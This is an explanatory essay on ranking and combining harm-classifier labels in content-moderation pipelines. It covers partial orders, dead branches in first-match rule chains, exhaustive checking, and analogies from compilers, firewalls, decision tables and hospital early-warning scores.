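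In a **total order**, any two different items can be ranked, as numbers can, while in a **partial order** some pairs have no ranking. If harms differ in both gravity and urgency, the natural ranking is partial. One harm outranks another if it is at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. A confession to an old killing is graver than name-calling in a live chat, but the name-calling is more urgent because a moderator can still stop it. The two are **incomparable**, meaning that neither outranks the other.

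Two harms can be incomparable without being equal. If they were equal, making one slightly worse would settle which ranks as more severe. But making the name-calling slightly nastier doesn't settle whether it should rank above the confession.

This matters in code because ordinary sorting functions expect every pair to be either ranked or equal. Give three findings grades from 1 to 3:

| Finding | Gravity | Urgency |
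|---|---|---|
| hateful comment on an old thread | 2 | 1 |
| name-calling in a live chat | 1 | 2 |
| confession to an old killing | 3 | 1 |

The confession outranks the hateful comment because it is graver and equally urgent. Neither is comparable with the name-calling. A developer might write a comparison function that returns "equal" for incomparable findings. If the findings arrive in the order shown, a sort that compares neighbors will treat the first two as equal and the last two as equal, and leave the list unchanged. The confession then stays below the hateful comment, which it should outrank. A different starting order may give the correct result, so a test could easily miss the fault.

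When two measures of severity rank harms in different orders, the pipeline can find every harm that no other harm outranks and respond to each of them. Alternatively, the developer can decide which measure comes first and use the other only to break ties, which turns the partial order into a ranking that any sorting function can handle. The second approach is simpler, but part of the ranking then reflects the developer's choice between incomparable harms.

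### A severity table for the thirteen labels

The table below ranks OpenAI's labels for a service where people write to each other or to a chatbot and reviewers can act on what they find. Each label has a grade from 1 to 3 for urgency (3 means minutes may matter, and 2 means acting the same day matters) and another for gravity, both assuming the label is correct. The labels are sorted by urgency, then by gravity.

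| Rank | Label | Urgency | Gravity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | self-harm/intent | 3 | 3 | the writer may be about to die |
| 1 | harassment/threatening | 3 | 3 | someone may be about to attack a particular person |
| 1 | hate/threatening | 3 | 3 | the label doesn't separate vague calls for violence from real plans |
| 2 | sexual/minors | 2 | 3 | a child may be suffering abuse, though not always at this moment |
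| 2 | self-harm/instructions | 2 | 3 | a reader could use the directions or give in to the encouragement |
| 2 | illicit/violent | 2 | 3 | the advice could lead to deaths, but preparation usually takes time |
| 3 | self-harm | 2 | 2 | it can influence vulnerable readers and may be the only sign of a writer at risk |
| 4 | harassment | 2 | 1 | the target may be suffering now, and a moderator can stop it |
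| 5 | hate | 1 | 2 | it harms a whole group, but usually not within hours |
| 5 | illicit | 1 | 2 | it includes serious crimes such as fraud, without the violence |
| 6 | sexual | 1 | 1 | it is often legal and mainly a question of where it belongs |
| 6 | violence | 1 | 1 | it includes news, fiction and films |
| 6 | violence/graphic | 1 | 1 | it can upset viewers, but a warning screen prevents most of that |

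These grades are judgments, and another company could reasonably change them. A site with many private messages and few films might grade "violence" higher, because the classifier's threat label is its least reliable and a missed threat may be labeled only "violence". On a service for children, "sexual/minors" may mean that an adult is grooming a child in the chat at that moment, which would justify an urgency of 3.

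Putting urgency first makes little difference here. Of the 78 pairs that the 13 labels form, only "harassment" with "hate" and "harassment" with "illicit" are incomparable. If gravity came first, "harassment" would drop below the other two and nothing else would change. Disagreements about the grades matter more. If a company gave sexual abuse of children its own gravity grade above 3, "sexual/minors" would become incomparable with all three labels at rank 1, and whichever measure came first would determine whether it ranked above or below them.

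The repair adds "violence" to every message labeled "violence/graphic". Because the two labels have the same rank, "violence/graphic" can never raise a message's rank. It can still affect the response, for example by adding a warning screen. A child label that implies its parent needs a higher rank than the parent to move a message up the queue.

In the table, "self-harm/intent" and "harassment/threatening" both have rank 1, so they tie for the invented message. They also tie for the variant with the old fight, because scores don't affect rank once a label counts as present. Breaking the tie by score would put "self-harm/intent" first in both versions. That is harmless if a reviewer will read the whole message, but if the pipeline acts only on the first label, the former partner again gets no protection.

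## Ordering the rules so that every branch can run

A simple way to apply a severity order in code is a chain of `if` and `else if` tests, in which the program runs the first rule whose condition is true and skips the rest. This method, called **first-match evaluation**, guarantees a single answer for every message, but a badly placed rule may never run.

### A chain with dead branches

Here is a short chain for a social network:

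```
if violence:                      blur the message behind a warning
else if harassment:               hide the message
else if harassment/threatening:   send to a person
else if self-harm:                hide the message
else if self-harm/intent:         offer crisis help
else:                             allow
```

The rule for threats on the third line is an **unreachable branch**, a rule that no input can trigger, even though each line looks sensible by itself. OpenAI defines "harassment/threatening" as harassment with something added, so any message that meets the third condition also meets the second, and the program hides the message and stops before it reaches the third line. The rule for suicidal intent is also unreachable if "self-harm/intent" always comes with "self-harm", which OpenAI's definitions don't guarantee.

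This mistake is easy to make because OpenAI lists every parent label just before its children. Alphabetical order also puts parents first, since "harassment" is the beginning of "harassment/threatening". If a developer wrote one rule per label in that order, and every slash meant strict nesting, seven of the thirteen rules could never run.

After the repair, the invented message has all five labels in the chain, so the pipeline blurs it and stops at the first rule.

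Now suppose "violence" had scored 0.48 instead of 0.58 and counted as absent. Without the repair, "harassment" is also absent, at 0.46, so the program reaches the third rule and sends the threat to a reviewer. The program gets that far only because the classifier's labels are inconsistent. With the repair, "harassment" is present, so the program hides the message and nobody reads it. The repair protects the threat label, as intended, but keeps the only rule that uses it from running.

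### Counting the label sets

With thirteen labels, a developer can count how often each rule would run. There are 8,192 possible label sets, and 1,215 of them are coherent if every slash means strict nesting. The repair function described earlier relies on only four implications, because the definitions don't support the other three. It leaves 3<sup>4</sup> × 2<sup>5</sup> = 2,592 possible sets, because each of the four nested pairs has three allowed combinations and each of the five other labels can be present or absent.

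| First rule to match | All 8,192 sets | 2,592 sets after the repair | 1,215 strictly nested sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 4,096 | 1,728 | 810 |
| harassment | 2,048 | 576 | 270 |
| harassment/threatening | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| self-harm | 512 | 144 | 108 |
| self-harm/intent | 256 | 72 | 0 |
| none (allow) | 256 | 72 | 27 |

All 1,024 label sets that reach the rule for threats contain "harassment/threatening" without "harassment". So the rule can run on raw output only when the classifier makes an error, and it can't run at all after the repair.

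After the repair, the rule for suicidal intent runs for 72 label sets, none of which includes "self-harm". Whether a suicidal writer gets crisis help therefore depends on whether the classifier also labels his message as promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm. If it does, the pipeline hides the message instead.

These are counts of label sets, not messages. Most real messages have no labels, and some of the 1,215 sets may never occur in practice, so 810 out of 1,215 doesn't mean that two-thirds of messages are violent. But if the count for a rule is zero, no message can trigger it.

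### Children before parents

The remedy is to test each child label before its parent. If "harassment/threatening" comes first, it runs on 405 of the 1,215 strictly nested sets, and "self-harm/intent", placed second, runs on another 324. The general rules for self-harm, harassment and violence can follow in order of severity, and every rule can run.

This order works with or without the repair because the rule for threats no longer depends on the parent label. The check for threats can also run inside the harassment branch, but only when the "harassment" label is present, so that design needs the repair.

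Sorting the rules by severity usually puts child labels before their parents, but a tie can leave the parent first. In the severity table above, "violence" and "violence/graphic" have the same rank, and "violence" is listed first. A chain of rules written in that order would have one unreachable rule, the one for "violence/graphic". Putting the child label first in a tie fixes this.

Even a chain in the right order can miss a serious finding. Of the 1,215 sets, 162 contain both "harassment/threatening" and "self-harm/intent", including the set for the invented message. In all 162, the pipeline refers the threat to a person and never reaches the rule that offers crisis help. If the two rules were reversed, it would offer crisis help but never refer the threat.

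A developer could add a rule for messages with both labels at the top of the chain, but covering every combination of the three labels at rank 1 takes seven rules, and including the three at rank 2 raises that to 63. It's easier to let several rules run on one message, if the pipeline can carry out more than one action.

### How compilers find unreachable branches

Error handling in programming languages has the same structure. Java sorts errors into classes, some more general than others, so a missing-file error is a special case of an input/output error. A program lists catch blocks, each for one class of error, and Java runs the first one that fits. OpenJDK's *JDK 4948126*, a report on Java's bug tracker, quotes the language's rule that no earlier block may catch the same class or a more general one. A program that breaks this rule normally won't compile.

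Python runs such a program, but the code checker Pylint reports an error. Pylint's *bad-except-order / E0701* gives the correct order, from more specific to more generic. Both tools can detect the wrong order because a programmer who creates a new class of error also declares its parent.

Rules ordered from specific to general can still include a branch that never runs. In an example from JetBrains' *Unreachable catch section*, a program can raise only a missing-file error and handles it first. The later block for input/output errors is legal Java but never runs, because no other input/output error can occur. JetBrains' programming tool detects this and offers to delete the block.

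Deleting a harm rule that never runs is usually the wrong fix. Someone presumably wrote the rule for threats because threats need a different response from insults, and deleting it would permanently leave threats without that response.

Some languages can check more complicated conditions. In the ML family, a programmer lists patterns, and the program uses the first one that fits the data. Maranget (2007), in *Warnings for pattern matching*, calls a clause useless if no value can reach it, and gives an algorithm for finding such clauses that he built into the OCaml compiler. In terms of rules, his test is:

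*a rule is useful if some input matches it and matches none of the rules before it.*

The algorithm looks for such an input one field at a time, discarding earlier rules that can no longer match. Suppose the first rule requires "harassment" to be true and the second requires "harassment/threatening" to be true. If "harassment" is false, the first rule can't match, so the algorithm discards it. With no earlier rule left, the algorithm marks the second rule as useful. But the input it found is a threat that isn't harassment, which the definitions rule out.

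Maranget acknowledges a related limitation in his algorithm, which assumes that every data type has at least one value and so won't flag a clause that only a nonexistent value could match. He considers this minor because nearly all types have values. It would be serious for harm labels, since about 85% of the 8,192 combinations are impossible under strict nesting.

A developer can get around this by storing related labels as one value. A single harassment field with the values "none", "ordinary" and "threatening" could replace two true-or-false fields. The program then can't represent a threat without harassment. If a rule for "ordinary or threatening" comes before a rule for "threatening", the compiler can detect that the second will never run. Rust's compiler could catch the same mistake. Its *Match exhaustiveness and redundancy algorithm* describes a check inspired by Maranget's.

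A code checker can find branches that can never run only if the code uses patterns. In a chain of `if` tests, a program typically looks up each label in a dictionary, as in `labels["harassment"]` and `labels["harassment/threatening"]`. An ordinary checker treats these as unrelated pieces of text, because nothing in the program declares that the second label implies the first. Score ranges cause a similar problem. If one rule tests for a score of at least 0.5 and the next for at least 0.8, the second can never run, but to detect this a checker has to compare the numbers and establish that both lookups return the same score.

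### Shadowed firewall rules

A firewall decides which data packets may enter or leave a network. According to *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), most firewalls resolve overlaps between their rules by applying the first one that matches, and this creates new errors. A network administrator writing firewall rules therefore faces much the same problem as a safety pipeline developer.

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes five faults within a single firewall, all of which have counterparts in harm rules.

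| Fault | What it means | Example with harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| shadowing | an earlier rule with a different action matches everything the later rule would | "harassment" before "harassment/threatening" |
| generalization | a later rule with a different action matches everything the earlier one does, and more | "harassment/threatening" before "harassment" |
| correlation | two rules with different actions partly overlap | "violence" and "harassment" |
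| redundancy | removing the rule would change nothing | "harassment" before "harassment/threatening", with the same action for both |
| irrelevance | no traffic that reaches the firewall can match the rule | a rule for "sexual/minors" when users send only images |

Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing as a critical error but generalization only as a warning, because administrators often use generalization on purpose to make an exception to a general rule. Testing a child label before its parent is such an exception. Correlation also gets only a warning, but in a safety pipeline it may be more dangerous than generalization, because when a message contains both a threat and a suicide plan, the order of the rules decides which one the pipeline acts on.

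In an experiment on how often people make these mistakes, 12 network administrators wrote rules for a given security policy, averaging about 40 rules for a single firewall. About 8% of the experts' rules had some fault, compared with 13% for administrators of intermediate skill and 27% for beginners. For a network with three firewalls, the rates were 18%, 26% and 39%. Many of the faulty rules were merely redundant, and the figures include faults that only merit a warning, so the share of shadowed rules was lower. Experience reduced such faults without eliminating them, though the experiment did not test safety pipelines directly.

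Rates were higher with several firewalls partly because one firewall can shadow another. If the first blocks some traffic, a rule in the second that accepts that traffic has no effect, even if each set of rules is correct when checked on its own. The same can happen when a company puts a general-purpose filter in front of its own safety rules.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, sells such a filter for chatbots. It classifies each prompt and lets the customer write rules based on the result. An action such as blocking is "terminating", meaning it stops the evaluation of any further rules (Cloudflare's *Rules*). One sample in Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* blocks prompts labeled as violent crimes or hate and returns a reply that ends, "Please rephrase your question." If the classifier labeled the invented message as both violent crime and self-harm, this rule would block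 it before it reached the chatbot's own rule for suicidal users, however well placed that rule was.

Along with the list of unsafe topics it finds, Cloudflare's classifier also returns a value that is true if it finds any (Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*). This value is in effect the parent of every category, although its name doesn't show this. If the first rule blocks whenever the value is true, no later rule about a specific unsafe topic can ever run.

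OpenAI's "flagged" value can cause the same fault, because `if flagged: block` at the top of a chain makes the rules for all thirteen labels unreachable. The reverse test, `if not flagged: allow`, is safer but can disable rules with low thresholds. A developer might offer crisis help at a "self-harm/intent" score of 0.02 or more, but a message that scores 0.10 probably won't be flagged, so the pipeline would allow it before checking the score.

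A rule may also never run because it tests for a value that the service never returns. Cloudflare's documentation gives two lists of topics for the same field. One uses the codes S1 to S14, and the other, in Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories*, has six names, such as "SELF_HARM_AND_SUICIDE". A rule that looks for "S11" will never run if the service returns the names.

Testing specific cases first is right only when evaluation stops at the first match. In Cloudflare, if an action doesn't stop evaluation, a later change generally overrides an earlier one, so a specific rule has to come after the general one.

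### Overlap checks in decision tables

Companies often write business rules, such as which loans to approve, as a **decision table** with one rule per row. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for such tables, makes the author declare what should happen when several rules match. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, describe five of these "hit policies":

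| Hit policy | If several rules match the same input |
|---|---|
| unique | the table is wrong, because at most one rule may match |
| any | the table is wrong unless the rules all give the same result |
| priority | the rule with the highest priority decides |
| first | the rule nearest the top decides |
| collect | all matching rules run, and the program combines their results |

An `if`–`else if` chain always uses the "first" policy, whether or not its author thought about overlaps. Having to choose a policy can expose those overlaps. For example, a developer who declares a table of harm rules "unique" and then checks it will learn that the rules for threats and suicidal intent can match the same message.

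Calvanese and colleagues call a rule **masked** if a higher-priority rule matches every input it matches. They suggest checking for masked rules under the "priority" policy and for overlaps under the "unique" policy. Harm rules need both checks, because a search for masked rules finds the dead branch in the faulty chain but misses the 162 sets in which the corrected chain still drops a finding. An overlap check reports those sets.

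A third check looks for sets of labels that no rule matches. Under strict nesting, the faulty chain has 27 of these, and it allows them all by default. One is the empty set, which the pipeline should allow. The other 26 contain only labels for hate, illicit advice or sexual content, and nine of those include "sexual/minors".

Comparing rules two at a time can miss a dead branch. Take three rules in this order:

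```
if violence:                         blur
else if harassment and not violence: hide
else if harassment:                  send to a person
```

Neither of the first two rules covers the third by itself, but together they do, because any message with harassment either has violence or doesn't. The definition of a masked rule compares only two rules, so a check based on it would pass this chain. Maranget's test would catch the fault because it looks for an input that none of the earlier rules match.

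Checks also require information about which inputs can occur. Calvanese, Montali and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Semantic DMN* with a table of rules for admitting cargo ships to a port. The table has no rule for ships at least 320 meters long that sit no more than 10 meters deep in the water, so it looks incomplete. But the list of existing ship types includes none with those dimensions, and a checker given that list finds the table complete.

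In the same example, a second table assigns ships an indoor or outdoor refueling area. The table has no faults by itself, but its outdoor rule can never run. That rule applies only to very long ships with a lot of leftover cargo, which cannot enter under the first table's rules.

The list of implications serves the same purpose for harm labels as the list of ships did in the earlier example. Without it, a checker treats a threat that isn't harassment as a possible input, so it reports that the late rule for threats can run.

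### Checking every label set

With a dozen or so labels, a program can try every combination. The function below takes the ordered list of rules, the labels, and the implications the developer has confirmed by reading the definitions. It counts how often each rule runs and how often an earlier rule prevents a later one from acting.

```
function check(rules, labels, implies):
    runs    = 0 for each rule and for "no match"
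    dropped = 0 for each pair of rules

    for each subset S of labels:
        if S has a child without a parent that implies requires:
            skip S

        matching = the rules whose conditions S meets, in order

        if matching is empty:
            add 1 to runs["no match"]
        else:
            first = the first rule in matching
            add 1 to runs[first]
            for each later rule in matching:
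                if its action differs from first's action:
                    add 1 to dropped[first, later rule]

    report each rule that has 0 runs
    report each pair that has dropped at least 1
    report the sets with no match, except the empty set
```

With thirteen labels and twenty rules, this takes at most 163,840 rule tests, which a laptop can run in well under a second. Each extra label doubles the work. The 23 default categories of NVIDIA's safety guard give about 8.4 million label sets, which is still manageable. Opir's 996 labels give far too many sets to test, but the function needs to include only the labels that the rules mention. If a chain uses twelve of them, there are at most 4,096 combinations. The implications must then include indirect ones, in case two of the twelve are connected through a label that no rule mentions.

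For the faulty chain and the four confirmed implications, the function reports that "harassment/threatening" never runs. With an empty list of implications, it reports 1,024 sets for that rule. A rule that runs in the second test but not in the first runs only when the classifier makes an error.

The corrected chain has no dead rules, but the function reports nine pairs in which one rule prevents another from acting. Two of these are intentional, since the threat rule should override the harassment rule, and the suicidal-intent rule should override the self-harm rule. A person has to judge the other seven. Blurring a violent message may be unnecessary if the pipeline is already sending it to a reviewer, but skipping crisis help because a message also contains a threat is clearly a fault.

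The result is reliable only if the list of implications is correct. If a developer wrongly declares that "self-harm/intent" implies "self-harm", the function will report the last rule of the faulty chain as dead, although it can run in 72 of the 2,592 sets. Moving the rule up the chain does no harm even if the report is wrong, but deleting it would take crisis help away from people whose messages the classifier had labeled correctly. Al-Shaer and colleagues designed their firewall tool to alert the administrator rather than correct the rules itself.

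Rules may also depend on facts other than labels, such as whether the user is a minor. The function can treat each such fact as one more label with no parent.

### Checking score thresholds

Some rules test scores instead of labels, and a score can take far too many values to try them all. Fortunately, most of the values are interchangeable. Consider two rules for "self-harm/intent":

```
if score >= 0.5:        offer crisis help
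else if score >= 0.8:   send to a person immediately
```

The two thresholds divide the scale into three intervals: below 0.5, from 0.5 up to 0.8, and 0.8 or above. The rules treat scores in the same interval alike, such as 0.51 and 0.79, so testing one score from each interval is enough. If every comparison is "at least", the lowest scores in the intervals can be used, which are 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The first rule matches both 0.5 and 0.8, and neither rule matches 0, so the second rule never runs. The invented message scored 0.83 for this label, but the pipeline would only show the writer a crisis line number.

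Calvanese and colleagues use the same idea for decision tables. They treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input, and their algorithm checks only the values where a box begins or ends. They tested it on tables they generated from loan data, with roughly 500 to 1,500 rules and up to seven inputs. Finding the overlaps took 0.2 to 31 seconds.

For harm scores, it's simpler to extend the function above, replacing "present or absent" with each label's test scores. Thirteen labels with two thresholds each give 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million, combinations. With three thresholds each, there are about 67 million, which may take a few minutes or more to test. If some rules use "more than" and others "at least", the developer should also test a value between each pair of neighboring thresholds and one above the highest. The method doesn't work for a rule that adds scores,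 because the total can cross a limit while every score stays within its interval.

The order of the rules also depends on the direction of the scale. For topics that customers define themselves, a lower score from Cloudflare means a closer match, and Cloudflare calls "less than 20" strict and "less than 50" permissive. Suppose a customer wants to block visitors who score below 20 and challenge the others who score below 50, to check that they are human. Both actions stop the evaluation, so the rule for scores below 20 has to come first.

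If the pipeline raises each parent's score to at least that of its child, the function should also skip combinations in which the child scores higher. But this can make it wrongly report a rule as dead. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for "harassment" and 0.3 for "harassment/threatening", so the function tests scores of 0 and 0.5 for the parent and 0 and 0.3 for the child. The only combination with the child present and the parent absent is a parent score of 0 and a child score of 0.3, which the function skips. It therefore misses real possibilities, such as a parent score of 0.45 and a child score of 0.40.

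Using both labels' thresholds for both scores solves this. Each label's test scores are then 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the function can test 0.3 for both, which makes the child present and the parent absent. No valid case is lost, because rounding both scores down to the nearest value on the same list never puts the child's score above the parent's.

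## Whether the worst label should decide alone

A chain of rules sorted by severity responds only to the most serious label, even when other labels are present. A pipeline can instead let the other labels affect its response. The **combining rule** is the code that turns several findings into one level of response, for example by taking the worst or by adding them up. Doctors have argued for decades about the same choice for patients with several injuries or abnormal vital signs, and they have far more data on it than anyone has for harm labels.

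### Four rules and two messages

Suppose a developer gives each label points according to its rank in the severity table above: 8 points for rank 1, 5 for rank 2, 3 for ranks 3 to 5, and 1 for rank 6. The pipeline uses the points to decide whether a reviewer reads a message immediately or later.

The first message is a plan for suicide, and its only label is "self-harm/intent", worth 8 points. The second is a long post that mocks another user, insults his religion, explains how to shoplift and glorifies an eating disorder. It has four labels ("harassment", "hate", "illicit" and "self-harm") worth 3 points each.

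| Combining rule | Immediate review if | Suicide plan | Post with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst finding | the highest label has 8 or more | 8, yes | 3, no |
| sum | the total is 12 or more | 8, no | 12, yes |
| weighted sum (worst label in full, the others at half) | the total is 8 or more | 8, yes | 7.5, no |
| sum with an override | the total is 12 or more, or any label has 8 | 8, yes | 12, yes |

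The sum delays review of the suicidal writer's message because the message has only one harm label. Lowering the sum's threshold to 8 would fix that, but would also send every message with three moderate labels to immediate review. The override catches the suicide plan without sending all those other messages to immediate review.

Taking the worst finding has the opposite weakness, since it gives the long post the same score as a single insult. The weighted sum distinguishes them, but one extra label can change how the post is handled. Adding the label "sexual", worth 1 point, would raise the post's weighted total to exactly 8 and move it to the front of the queue.

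Adding labels also requires more information than a severity order contains. The order is enough to find the worst label, because it ranks a suicide plan above an insult, but it doesn't specify how many insults should count as much as one suicide plan. If the developer had given rank 1 labels 20 points instead of 8, the sum would also have put the suicide plan first, and the ranking doesn't determine which number is right.

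### One fact counted twice

A message containing only "I'm going to break your jaw" would plausibly get "harassment/threatening" (8 points), its parent "harassment" (3) and "violence" (1), for a total of 12. Under the plain sum, it goes to immediate review while the suicide plan waits at 8 points, although both have rank 1. The threat gets a higher total because three of OpenAI's labels cover it.

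Repairing the labels can also change the total. If the classifier had missed "harassment", the message would have had 9 points before the repair and 12 after, while the worst finding would have stayed at 8.

Labels with similar meanings cause the same problem even when they aren't parent and child. In the long post, the insult to the other user's religion might account for both "harassment" and "hate". The post would then contain three separate problems, worth 9 points, and fall short of the threshold of 12.

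A developer who wants to add up label scores should therefore group the labels by the fact they describe and count only the highest score in each group. "Self-harm/intent" and "self-harm" belong in one group even though the first doesn't strictly imply the second. The invented message from the man who threatens his former partner and himself has five labels worth 23 points in total, but it describes only two dangers, worth 8 points each. Grouping can undercount, though. In the variant where he describes an old fight, "violence" refers to a separate event, and a developer can't tell that from the labels alone.

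The choice of rule matters only for items with several labels, and the share of such items depends heavily on the list of labels and the sample. They made up about a third of the unsafe conversations that Mo and colleagues relabeled. In the OpenAI traffic that Markov and colleagues described, they made up at most about one in six of the labeled samples, counting only general labels. Neither figure separates messages with two harms from messages with one harm that was given two labels.

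### Two labels that mean more together

Sometimes a second label changes the meaning of the first. Suppose a man insults his former partner and asks where he can buy a gun without a background check. The labels might be "harassment" (3 points) and "illicit/violent" (5), for a total of 8, well below the 12 points of the post about shoplifting and eating disorders. Most reviewers would surely want to see the man's message before that post. Changing the points for the separate labels can't fix this, because raising them would also raise the scores of ordinary insults and ordinary questions about guns. The developer has to list the combination as a separate finding.

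Scores create a further difficulty, because the separate probabilities of two labels don't determine the probability that both apply. Imagine two messages, each with a 0.5 probability of containing sexual content and a 0.5 probability of involving a minor. The first uses a slang phrase that refers either to sex with a child or to something harmless that involves neither sex nor a child. The second describes either an adult couple having sex or a parent bathing a child.

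| Message | Both | Sexual content only | Minor only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slang phrase | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| couple or bath | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two messages have identical separate scores, but the first has a 50% chance of describing child sexual abuse and the second has none. Multiplying the scores would give 0.25 for both messages, which is wrong in both cases.

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) give an example with these same probabilities in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*. If the two kinds of message are equally common, a quarter of all messages have both labels, as would be expected if the labels were independent. A developer who counted how often the labels occur together would therefore find no connection, even though for any given message, knowing one label determines the other.

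Whether this matters depends on what counts as a mistake. Dembczyński and colleagues compare several measures of error:

| Measure | What it penalizes | Probabilities needed for the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming loss | each wrong label | separate |
| rank loss | each pair of labels in the wrong order | separate |
| subset 0/1 loss | any label set that isn't entirely right | joint, at least enough to find the most probable set |

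A classifier can minimize Hamming loss by marking every label whose probability is above 0.5, but the resulting set of labels can be certainly wrong. Suppose a message has three equally likely readings, and a different pair of three labels applies in each. Every label then has a probability of two-thirds, so the classifier marks all three, even though only two apply in any reading.

The two approaches agree if the labels are independent given the message, or if the most probable label set has a probability of at least one-half. Otherwise they can differ widely. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the classifier that gets the most label sets fully correct can have a Hamming loss almost (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 2) above the minimum, where *m* is the number of labels. For thirteen labels, that is 11/15, or about 73 percentage points. This is the worst case over all possible distributions, and real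 labels are unlikely to come near it.

The same distinction applies to combining rules. A developer can calculate the expected total from the labels' separate probabilities, but needs their joint probabilities to calculate the chance that the total reaches a threshold, or the expected worst finding. Suppose each of the two labels in the ambiguous messages is worth 8 points. The expected total is 8 for each message, but the chance that the true total reaches 12 is 0.5 for the slang phrase and 0 for the other message. The expected worst finding is 4 for the slang phrase, which may be harmless, and 8 for the other message, which always has exactly one of the labels.

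Separate scores at least limit the joint probability, which can't exceed the lower score or fall below the sum of the scores minus 1. If the invented message's scores are accurate probabilities, the chance that it contains both a suicide plan and a threat is between 0.45 (0.83 + 0.62 − 1) and 0.62. For two scores of 0.5, the limits are 0 and 0.5, a range too wide to be useful. A combined label such as "sexual/minors" avoids the problem because its score directly estimates the chance that both conditions hold.

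### Adding up vital signs

British hospitals use a sum with an override to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians of London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. A nurse measures six signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness. Each sign gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more. Under the 2012 guidance, staff call a doctor if the total is 5 or more or if any single sign scores 3.

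A patient with a systolic blood pressure of 88 and no other abnormal sign gets 3 points from that one sign, so the nurse calls a doctor. Another patient has an oxygen saturation of 95%, a temperature of 38.5°C, a pulse of 100 and a systolic pressure of 105. Each is worth 1 point, and the nurse doesn't call anyone for a total of 4.

In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested whether the override is worth having. They used 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, England, in 2010 and 2011. For each total score, they calculated the odds that a patient would die, have a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly enter intensive care within 24 hours, relative to a patient with a total of 5.

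| Total | Any sign at 3? | Calls a doctor? | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | either | yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0.54 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.41 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.20 |

The patient with low blood pressure falls in the fourth row and the one with four mild abnormalities in the third, so NEWS requires a doctor for the patient with the lower odds. The difference between those two rows wasn't statistically significant. But the odds at a total of 5 were significantly higher, about four times those at a total of 3 with one extreme sign, although NEWS requires the same response to both.

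The override also added a lot of work. With the total alone, nurses would have called a doctor 220 times a day and detected 2.99 events a day, or 93.6% of them. With the override, they would have made 307 calls a day and detected 3.08 events, or 96.3%. The 87 extra calls a day would have detected one more event about every 11 days. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls per additional event, compared with 74 calls per event using the total alone.

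Jarvis and colleagues calculated these figures from records, so they show when staff would have had to call a doctor under the rules, not whether the call would have saved anyone. During the study, the hospitals required a call only at a total of 6, but staff could ask for help whenever they were worried. They may have done so more often for a patient with one alarming sign, and a single failing organ is also easier to recognize and treat. Either would make extreme signs look less dangerous than they are. The data came from one group of hospitals and didn't include treatment. Several of the researchers had helped develop the score that NEWS is based on, which was designed to work as a total. Two of the researchers held shares in the company whose software collected the data.

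They wrote that it would be wrong not to call for help when a single sign is extreme enough, even if the total is low. A temperature of 35°C or below, for example, carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5. But they also wrote that NEWS awards its 3 points too early, and suggested more extreme cutoffs for the override, or using a single 3 only to check the patient more often.

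NEWS2, the 2017 revision of the score, kept the override. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) rates a single 3 as low to medium risk and a total of 5 or 6 as medium. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse informs the medical team after a single 3, and the team decides whether the patient needs more care. At a total of 5, the nurse must also request an urgent assessment.

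Other organizations give the single extreme sign a different weight. British guidance on sepsis, as summarized by Primary Care Notebook, raises a patient's risk by one level when the sign is present, so a total of 3 or 4 moves from low to moderate and 5 or 6 from moderate to high. The US Veterans Health Administration advises that a single score of 3 shouldn't lead to intervention by itself.

Nurses seem to apply their own override. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied patients with lung disease in Nottingham during nights and weekends. Only 6.5% of scores of 5 or more led to an urgent medical review. When the total was exactly 5, staff asked for a review in 6.8% of cases with an extreme sign and 2.3% of cases without one. About 15% of the reviews were for patients with totals below 5.

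### Hospitals that don't add

Some hospitals call for help as soon as any one sign crosses a limit, without calculating a total. Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020), in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, compared such a system with NEWS2 on 1,586 emergency patients in Oslo. A NEWS2 total above 6 predicted death better than the single signs did, but neither predicted it well. The two were about equally accurate for admission to intensive care and for critical care in the emergency department, such as intubation. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the single signs had the stronger association with critical care in the emergency department.

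Oslo's limits are mostly more extreme than the NEWS2 cutoffs for 3 points. For example, its system reacts to an oxygen saturation below 85%, while NEWS2 gives 3 points at 91%. The study therefore fits the suggestion that an override needs stricter cutoffs, though it didn't compare the two sets of cutoffs. Its results were also somewhat biased toward the single signs, because staff had used Oslo's system to select many of the patients for the most urgent group.

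Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, make a much stronger claim for acting on a single sign. Their hospital in North Chicago uses a list of 14 signs, any one of which brings a nurse and a doctor from intensive care within ten minutes. Of the 182 patients who triggered a response, only 10 had the 7 points on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) needed to call the same team, and 158 had 4 or fewer. Yet 58 of the 182 went to intensive care.

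These figures can't show that single signs work better, because they cover only patients whom the single signs had already flagged. The data would omit any patient with five mild abnormalities and no extreme one. Also, 47% of the signs that triggered a response have no equivalent in NEWS. The most common of these was "condition of concern", which lets staff call for help on their own judgment. The hospital may have caught more patients because it checked for more signs, rather than because it didn't add them up. It had 0.8 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions, against 1.4 to 11.8 in a study of other veterans' hospitals, but there was no comparison group with similar patients.

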